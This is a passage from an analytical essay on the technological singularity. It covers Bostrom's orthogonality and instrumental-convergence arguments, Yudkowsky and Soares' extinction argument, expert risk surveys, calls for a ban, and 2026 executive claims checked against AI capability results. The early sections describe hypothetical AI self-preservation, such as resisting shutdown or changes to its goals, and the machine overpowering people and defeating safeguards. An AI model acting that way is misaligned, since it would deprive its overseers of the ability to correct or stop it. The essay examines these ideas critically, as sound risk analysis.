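Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths can object that a mind far surpassing ours would presumably discover those truths, and that anyone who fully understood that cruelty was wrong would be moved to avoid it. One reply is David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom argues that even if Hume is wrong and moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths fully.

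He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have an agonizing operation next Tuesday than a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man can still book the surgeon, arrange time off and choose the cheapest hospital as efficiently as anyone else.

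The reply depends on what "intelligence" means. In this paper Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to the general intelligence the definition requires. His earlier essay on superintelligence counted wisdom as part of intelligence, and someone who thinks wisdom includes caring about the right things could fairly say that a sand-counting machine isn't superintelligent in that sense. The machine could still outthink everyone at physics and politics, which is enough to meet the definition and to make it dangerous.

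The thesis is about what is possible, but people often cite it to support stronger claims. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. This doesn't show that bad goals are likely, because developers don't choose goals at random. Bostrom notes that skilled designers might give a machine the goal they intended, and that an uploaded person might keep human motives. He also warns that the thesis doesn't imply that it is easy to give a machine any particular goal.

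### What a prediction of doom adds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put their prediction in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Inside, they limit it to a superintelligence that somebody builds with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. To get from such a machine to everyone's death, they need at least four further claims:

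1. **Goals.** The machine ends up wanting things that its makers didn't intend. The book argues that engineers grow a modern AI by training it, without writing its motives line by line, and that training instills drives only loosely related to the behavior it rewards. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
2. **Conflict.** People are in the way. The machine could use the matter and energy that keep us alive, or it fears that we will switch it off or build a rival.
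3. **Power.** The machine can defeat everyone who tries to stop it.
4. **Failed safeguards.** Nobody notices the problem and corrects it in time.

Bostrom's paper gives some support to the claim about conflict. He argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals. The sand counter, for example, can't finish the beach if someone turns it off or changes its goal. He calls this instrumental convergence. The tendency has exceptions and is strongest for goals that reach far into the future, so a machine whose only goal was to finish one proof by noon would have little reason to seek power over others.

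The claim about power is weak for a mind that only just meets the definition. A single mind slightly better than the most capable person would face eight billion people, with their armies and their own computers. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a far more capable mind, for which the claim is much more plausible, so even if their whole argument is correct, it doesn't apply to every singularity.

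Much of the disagreement is about safeguards. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can study a weak AI safely, but that they learn too little from this about one strong enough to take over, and they can't learn from a mistake that kills them. Optimists answer that each generation will be only a little stronger than the last, so most lessons will carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown why a clean record with weaker systems is less reassuring than it looks. But to justify certainty that everyone would die, they would also have to show that every safeguard would fail.

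Most other warnings come as probabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is typical. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher estimates, including about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it is partly a forecast of what governments will do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei. Both figures include catastrophes that some people would survive, so they aren't directly comparable to Irving's.

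### What a prediction of paradise adds

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is best known in this debate for saying that the takeoff has started, but Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, also predicts how things will turn out. In the 2030s, he writes, intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant", and with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. This takes extra premises too:

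1. **Alignment.** AI systems reliably learn what people collectively want over the long term, and act on it.
2. **Distribution.** Superintelligence is cheap and widely available, and no person, company or country controls too much of it.
3. **Production.** Robots, factories and power plants multiply fast enough to turn good ideas into goods.
4. **Adjustment.** People who lose their jobs share in the new wealth and find other things worth doing.

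Altman states most of these and presents the first two as tasks still to be done, so his paradise is more conditional than the essay's tone suggests.

His example shows how hard alignment is. He says social media feeds understand very well what users want in the next few minutes and exploit it to the detriment of what they want in the long run. Making the feeds more intelligent would not fix this and might make them better at it. There may also be no such thing as "what we collectively want" when people want opposite things, as they do about national borders.

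Altman expects people who lose their jobs to find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution. But displaced weavers could move to work that no machine could do, and a machine that surpassed everyone at every task would leave no such work. Altman answers that people care about other people and not much about machines. This argument is convincing for musicians and nursery teachers but less convincing for accountants.

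Physical limits can also slow production. If a superhuman chemist designed a drug to slow aging, doctors would still need years to find out whether patients aged more slowly. Altman expects robots that build more robots to remove many physical bottlenecks, and they might, but they can't shorten a clinical trial of that kind. Kurzweil's paradise also requires people to succeed in extending their lives and connecting their brains to computers.

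The two predictions rest on opposite assumptions about alignment. Altman thinks people can achieve it, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't with anything like today's methods. But refuting one prediction doesn't establish the other. If alignment worked perfectly and the machine obeyed one dictator, there would be no extinction, but also no paradise for anyone except the dictator and his circle.

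### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the fullest published figures on both extremes in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The paper came out two years later.

The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. It defined this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among 2,704 answers, the median probability was 10 percent for extremely good and 5 percent for extremely bad.

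Some 64 percent of respondents gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a chance above zero. Of the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad one, and 59 percent of the pessimists put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely good one. High-level machine intelligence isn't quite what the definition describes, since it could consist of many machines that each do one job. But the answers show that most of these researchers don't think the arrival of superhuman machines determines what happens next.

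Each respondent also got one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
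| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

In the last row, the median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI by any cause, which looks impossible because the second includes the first. But different people answered each question, and people tend to give round numbers. The share who answered 10 percent or more was 47 percent for the broader question and 51 percent for the one about losing control, which was enough to move the median from 5 percent to 10. The medians are therefore much less precise than they look.

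Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence for some of them. That assumption is useful for judging the outcome, because it separates what such machines would do from whether anyone will build them.

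Grace, in *FAQ*, answers the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond. About 15 percent of roughly 20,000 people took part, the invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the concern about who took the survey, but less of an answer to Dietterich's point about framing, because asking someone for the probability of extinction may itself produce a number above zero.

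Other groups give very different numbers. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median forecaster with a strong track record put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median member of a self-selected audience at Harvard chose the 40 to 60 percent range before the event.

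Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* reports on a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers. This result needn't contradict Grace and colleagues, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and worry more about other things. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86 percent of respondents found the spread of false information seriously concerning, more than for any other scenario.

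*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that many AI experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Grace claims that the answers disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, but she doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts.

### Demanding a ban without predicting doom

Someone can want to stop superhuman AI without believing that it would certainly kill us. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Its early signers included Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

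The text describes human extinction as a potential risk and lists it alongside economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom. A signer could think extinction quite unlikely and still support a ban. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and many people would ban a technology with that expected death toll. A signer could even be sure that superintelligence would be safe but believe that the public should decide. The Statement also allows for an end to the ban, which would make little sense if doom were certain.

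The Statement concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition of the singularity requires a smaller lead, so a company could in principle bring about a singularity without building anything the Statement would prohibit.

A ban has drawbacks. If superhuman AI would cure diseases, people will die waiting for it, and a country that stops alone may only let another take the lead. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyzes the second problem as a game in which each of two parties decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. He also argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, which is equally a reason for caution and for distrusting anyone who is certain about them.

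Milder demands rest on even fewer assumptions. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion has probably shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show by how much.

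### The rapture of the nerds

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and critics have repeated the joke since. Many American evangelicals believe that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture. Like the Rapture, the singularity in Kurzweil's books would end death and is expected soon enough for many readers to hope to see it.

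Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, took the comparison further in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), setting popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec beside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found in both the same discontent with the present world and the human body, and the same expectation of a new world with better bodies, though the popular books expect technological evolution rather than God to bring it about. He also argued that such promises help researchers win funding and prestige.

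The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. She compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among people who hope to escape death through technology. His *On Not Dying* (2020) treats their hope more as a product of secular thinking about mind and matter than as disguised religion.

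Vinge's lecture can support either reading, since he calls the coming changes "transcendental events" and ends with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has grown beyond our comprehension. Kurzweil rejects the label and says that his view rests on understanding, not faith. The comparison also fits predictions of doom, since ancient apocalypses involved much destruction. Karanam quotes a description of Yudkowsky as the "guru of the AI apocalypse".

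All this is good evidence about why some people find the singularity attractive, and it might be a reason to trust their forecasts less. Believers who were mainly hoping to be saved might predict a singularity just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in 2012 against a collection of AI predictions and found no such pattern. They did find that over a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which is a good reason to ignore a date given without an argument, from anyone.

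The motives of believers aren't evidence of whether a machine is more intelligent than people. When Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", the astronomer Fred Hoyle and others suspected him of trying to bring the Creation into physics. Astronomers settled the matter in the 1960s by detecting the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and they didn't need to know Lemaître's religious hopes to do so. An examiner who tests a machine against the most capable human can likewise ignore its builders' hopes of heaven.

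## Testing the claims of 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2025 and 2026, the heads of three large AI developers announced that the singularity had begun or was about to. All three have products to sell, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. None of the three defined "singularity" precisely enough for the claims to be tested.

### What the executives said

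Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He never defines "singularity", and his next sentence describes humanity as "close to building digital superintelligence", so he didn't think it existed yet. He later says that ChatGPT is, in some big sense, "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", because hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day. This resembles the definition that takes the most capable person as the baseline, but the number of people who rely on something measures its influence, and would be high for electricity grids too.

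Gradual acceleration is the sense that best fits Altman's essay. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve, which is hard to reconcile with an event horizon, since a smooth exponential curve has no special point to cross. In remarks he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or longer. Altman describes something like a soft takeoff. But a soft takeoff can be well under way for years before anyone builds a mind that surpasses people, so its start doesn't meet the definition.

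Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made the boldest claims. At the beginning of 2026 he said "we have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). In a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported on January 7, he called the singularity a point of no return, like an event horizon, at which AI accelerates and surpasses human intelligence. Yet at Davos that month he predicted that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of 2026 and would arrive no later than 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). If the singularity includes surpassing human intelligence, this forecast implies that it had not yet happened when Musk announced it.

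He then moved it again. On January 31, he reacted to a social network for AI agents by writing "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). By the summer he had a new argument, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026): "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true, but it doesn't support the second, because computers were already superhuman at many things in 1993, when Vinge still placed the singularity in the future.

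Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time, was more careful. He ended a Google conference on May 19, 2026, by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Asked about the remark a few hours later, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the word, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". Taken literally, this can never be false, because it is true of people in any era.

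Hassabis's word "foothills" is more informative, since it implies that the singularity is still ahead. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner. AGI alone would only match human intelligence. In June he told an audience at Stanford that in ten years people would realize they had been standing in the foothills, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). That remark is a forecast of how 2026 will look from 2036, so nobody can check it yet.

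Altman went further than Hassabis on July 25, when the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." News outlets quoted no definition from the interview, so they supplied their own:

- In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the singularity is the point at which AI can improve itself.
- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes it as AI surpassing humans.
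- In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, it is the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself.

Only the second of these is close to the definition. The three make different claims, all based on the same short sentence.

By December, Altman seemed to have retreated from his claim in July, less than five months earlier, that the singularity had begun. In a podcast released on the 6th, he said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. That would mean it had not yet begun. He may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that he was speaking loosely both times.

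His other remarks in that interview suggest he now thinks that greater-than-human intelligence and full recursive self-improvement are both still to come. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him on the difficulty of predicting what models will do as they "get much smarter than people". Altman also wanted limits on recursive self-improvement and described the full version as a button that nobody has pushed. So his December remarks count against his July announcement in ABC's sense as well as the definition's.

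| Date | Speaker | Claim | Sense given | What the speaker said about greater-than-human AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | "the takeoff has started" | None, though gradual acceleration fits | Humanity is close to building it |
| January 2026 | Musk | "we have entered the Singularity" | A point of no return | It might come by the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | "the foothills of the singularity" | "the era that we're in" | Even AGI could be four years away |
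| July 2026 | Altman | "in the singularity" | None | Nothing in the remarks that news outlets quoted |
| December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | None | Models much smarter than people seem still to come |

### What the denials assume

The people who say the singularity hasn't come use different definitions too, and most of theirs ask for more than greater-than-human intelligence.

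In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science, complains that none of the executives has said what he means by "singularity". Marcus therefore tries several senses of the word and argues that none has been met. AI has not brought an age of abundance, and people can still switch it off. Kurzweil's prediction that people will become much smarter by merging with AI through brain interfaces has not come true. The future is no harder to predict than before, and no machine comes near Good's ultraintelligent machine.

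He may be right about every standard on his list, but Vinge's definition could still apply, because he doesn't list it or mention Vinge. Good's standard is the closest, but it requires a wide margin over the best people in every field.

Marcus also points out that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly begun rehiring. This is relevant because Vinge's lecture lists the automation of higher and higher jobs among the symptoms of an approaching singularity. But it is weak evidence about the event itself, since a superhuman machine could be running in a laboratory before it had any effect on employment.

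His most useful evidence is a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. Live Science names some of them, including writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. By Marcus's count in the summer of 2026, AI could do at most two of the ten. But the list compares AI with the best experts in each field, and hardly any Nobel laureate could also write an Oscar-worthy screenplay.

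In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who both work at the university, say that the term has a precise meaning, which they credit to Vinge's 1993 lecture. In their version, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, which sets off an acceleration that people can no longer predict or control.

Vinge instead named the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the coming change, then asked, "What are the consequences of this event?" Self-improvement appears only in his answer, as a prediction about successors and not a requirement that a machine rewrite itself. Riemer and Peter's wording also leaves out enhanced people, who can bring about a singularity on two of Vinge's four routes. One passage in his lecture does support them, where he calls an intellectual runaway the essence of the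 singularity. But it conflicts with another passage in the same lecture, so it's hard to call the meaning precise.

The difference matters because most of their argument is about self-improvement, which the definition doesn't require. Creating a superhuman mind that never improved would still count as the singularity. They explain that training fixes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and that the model can't change them while it runs. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start. That is a fair description, although AI now does a good deal of the work on its own successors.

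The fixed parameters are a separate problem because they keep a system from learning from experience. Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Such a recruit could answer almost any question but wouldn't remember what had gone wrong earlier in the week. Notes and other records help, but a system with this limitation will still struggle to surpass a capable person over a whole year's work, which bears directly on general intelligence.

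Riemer and Peter also object that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". If so, it wouldn't make sense to call AI less intelligent than people either, yet they tell readers that today's systems don't exceed human intelligence. They could make a better argument from their own observation that AI far exceeds people at some tasks but is hopeless at others that any child can do. A system that does worse than a child at even one important task fails the every-task rule, which doesn't depend on a single scale.

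Seth's requirement is the most demanding. He told Live Science that the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". The first half has some support in Vinge's later work. In 2010 Vinge imagined creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", though his 1993 wording was only "greater than human intelligence". The second half describes a consequence of such intelligence, and requiring it would rule out a superhuman machine that its owners hardly used.

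Seth is more persuasive when he says that feeling we have reached a critical moment is no evidence that we have, because an exponential curve gives that impression at every point. Altman makes a similar observation in his essay to reassure people that living through the singularity will be manageable. But then he needs some reason other than this impression to say that the takeoff has started.

Brian Jackson, an industry analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The definition requires neither. Musk and others have cited security incidents involving AI as signs of the singularity, but such an incident can show at most skill at one kind of work.

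### Vinge's forecast window

One of the two deadlines in Vinge's March 1993 lecture has passed. He wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Taken literally, that meant by March 2023, and hardly anybody thinks it existed then.

Vinge added the second deadline because a colleague, Charles Platt, pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A prediction that is always thirty years away can't be proved wrong, so Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable. In 2010, when friends asked whether the world was on schedule, he repeated the range and called the singularity the most likely outcome that didn't involve a catastrophe.

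Vinge's forecast window is still open in December 2026, with a little over four years left. If Altman had been right in July, in the definition's sense, the singularity would have fallen inside that window. If no greater-than-human mind exists yet, one could still arrive in time. The forecast can't settle the present dispute because it is consistent with both sides. Even if 2031 begins without a singularity, that won't strictly refute the forecast, since Vinge said only that he would be surprised.

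### Mathematics, with and without mathematicians

AI's greatest successes so far have been in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

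The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He later confirmed a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The proof is correct, but checking it doesn't show who had the ideas.

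Alpöge's statement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives some idea of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered the work toward a part of the real problem that resembled it. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is a step that needs a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of a million terms would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expects this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

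Two days later, Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because if it had, nobody would have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide the process for months. His point shows that Claude didn't do the work alone, but not that Claude was the weaker partner. Alpöge couldn't have done it alone either, and nobody else had managed it in 167 years. The two are in the same position as Vinge's PhD with a good workstation, except that the workstation now contributes a large share of the ideas.

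In other results the human share was smaller:

- In August 2026 Claude turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The theorem itself was already more than thirty years past its first announcement, so Claude knew where it was going.
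- The same month, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but found a new result along the way. According to Anthropic, it offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Mathematicians examined the work afterward.
- In October OpenAI released a large batch of results on open problems. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results from Quanta Magazine, most of which took a single prompt. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, gives the number as 722 manuscripts. On either count, people's part in most of them was probably little more than choosing the problem and judging the answer.

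The human contribution to one of the year's most famous results is disputed. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method, which is often the hardest part of a proof.

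In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, in which the equations break down with no outside force. The proof relied heavily on AI, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026), but two mathematicians led the project.

The OpenAI agents are also hard to compare with one person, because ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. A research community is a fairer comparison, and the agents were first to solve a problem that such a community had worked on for decades. This is impressive evidence about collectives in one field, but it doesn't show that any single agent was a better mathematician than Tao.

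Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of mental endeavors. That is a reasonable view of what AI can now find and prove. It is less clear whether AI alone is a better mathematician than the best person, because Alpöge contributed an idea of where to look, and having such ideas is a large part of being a mathematician.

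### Outside mathematics

Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about how far this success will spread. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalize to anything people can test definitively. Marcus thinks mathematics is a special case, because Lean can check a proof line by line and Claude could draw on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. He argues that biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which led to much less than people expected.

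The answer matters a great deal here, since the definition requires general intelligence and mathematics is one subject.

Results in physics give Yudkowsky some support. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several answers looked wrong at first but turned out to be right, because the model had found mistakes in the human solutions. However, people chose the problems and stated them precisely, which physicists normally have to do themselves. The test therefore shows that the model can calculate at an expert level, with fewer mistakes than the experts who wrote the solutions, but it shows little about the model's ability in the rest of physics.

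Forecasting questions cover many subjects, and nobody knows the answers until the events happen. AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Luck affects who wins a single contest, so a comparison of teams is better evidence. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. People built the bots, which then had to assess the evidence on their own. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025 they had led by 20 points.

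A tie with the best human forecasters doesn't meet the definition, which requires greater-than-human intelligence. It is still evidence against the idea that AI is good only where a program can check each step. If the trend continues, AI may well beat the best forecasters in the next comparison.

The evidence least favorable to the claims comes from ordinary work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The best result was in analyzing a data center, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

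On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Epoch AI's staff contributed the standard for judging the work, since the models often failed to recognize good work.

Epoch AI is a small organization that does unusual work, so these tasks are not a fair sample of what people do. Its employees probably also had an advantage from knowing what their colleagues wanted. Even so, the results fit a pattern in which AI is furthest ahead of people when someone has stated the problem and a correct answer is easy to recognize, roughly level when the correct answer is known only later, and behind when the job includes deciding what a good answer would be. Yudkowsky's prediction and Marcus's doubts both fit this pattern, because neither man expects AI to succeed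 quickly at work that nobody can test.

### The verdict under each baseline

The average adult should be the easiest person for AI to outperform, and AI already does so in mathematics, physics and forecasting. But Live Science reports that people still do much better on ARC-AGI, which tests whether a system can teach itself new skills from unfamiliar visual problems. People generally score close to 100 percent, while the best AI score on July 24 was 30.2 percent. Developers have released stronger models since, so that figure may be out of date. On that evidence, the claim that AI beats the average adult at every kind of thinking was false in the summer, and supporting it now would require a newer score.

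The natural baseline for the definition is the most capable unenhanced person, and the evidence on whether AI has passed it is mixed. No one person could match the range of current models in mathematics, physics and programming. Yet an Epoch AI employee, presumably not the most capable person in history, does better work than the models on every task the group tried. The answer depends on how much weight each kind of ability gets. Learning from experience and judging what matters seem central to general intelligence, since a long project goes badly without them, and AI has passed the baseline only if they count as minor abilities. "Not yet" is therefore the better answer, although a reasonable person who gave far more weight to mathematics could disagree.

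The claims could also be true if Altman and Musk have seen something that the public hasn't. Companies have stronger models than they release, and Häggström notes that Alpöge worked with an unreleased one. Test results comparing such a model with capable people across a wide range of tasks would be much stronger evidence than statements on a podcast.

Whether AI has surpassed humanity's combined output depends on how much it still relies on people. Axios reported in August that people still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computers that train the models. The table covers the other baselines in the order discussed earlier and adds mathematics as a separate case.

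| Baseline | Verdict | The fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Disputed | AI is far ahead at mathematics and physics, but in July the best model scored 30.2% on puzzles that most people can solve |
| Most capable single person | Disputed, with "not yet" the better answer | No person has the models' range, but none of six models met an employee's standard on any of Epoch AI's tasks |
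| Best expert in mathematics alone | Disputed | Claude outpaced Alpöge near the end of the Riemann proof, but he had chosen the approach |
| Best expert in each field | Not met | Professional forecasters still tie with the best bots, and Epoch AI's staff beat the models |
| Good's "any man however clever" | Not met | A machine that ties at forecasting doesn't far surpass people at everything |
| Bostrom's nearly every field | Not met | AI has no large lead in work where people must judge what a good answer is |
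| Humanity's combined output | Not met | People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers |
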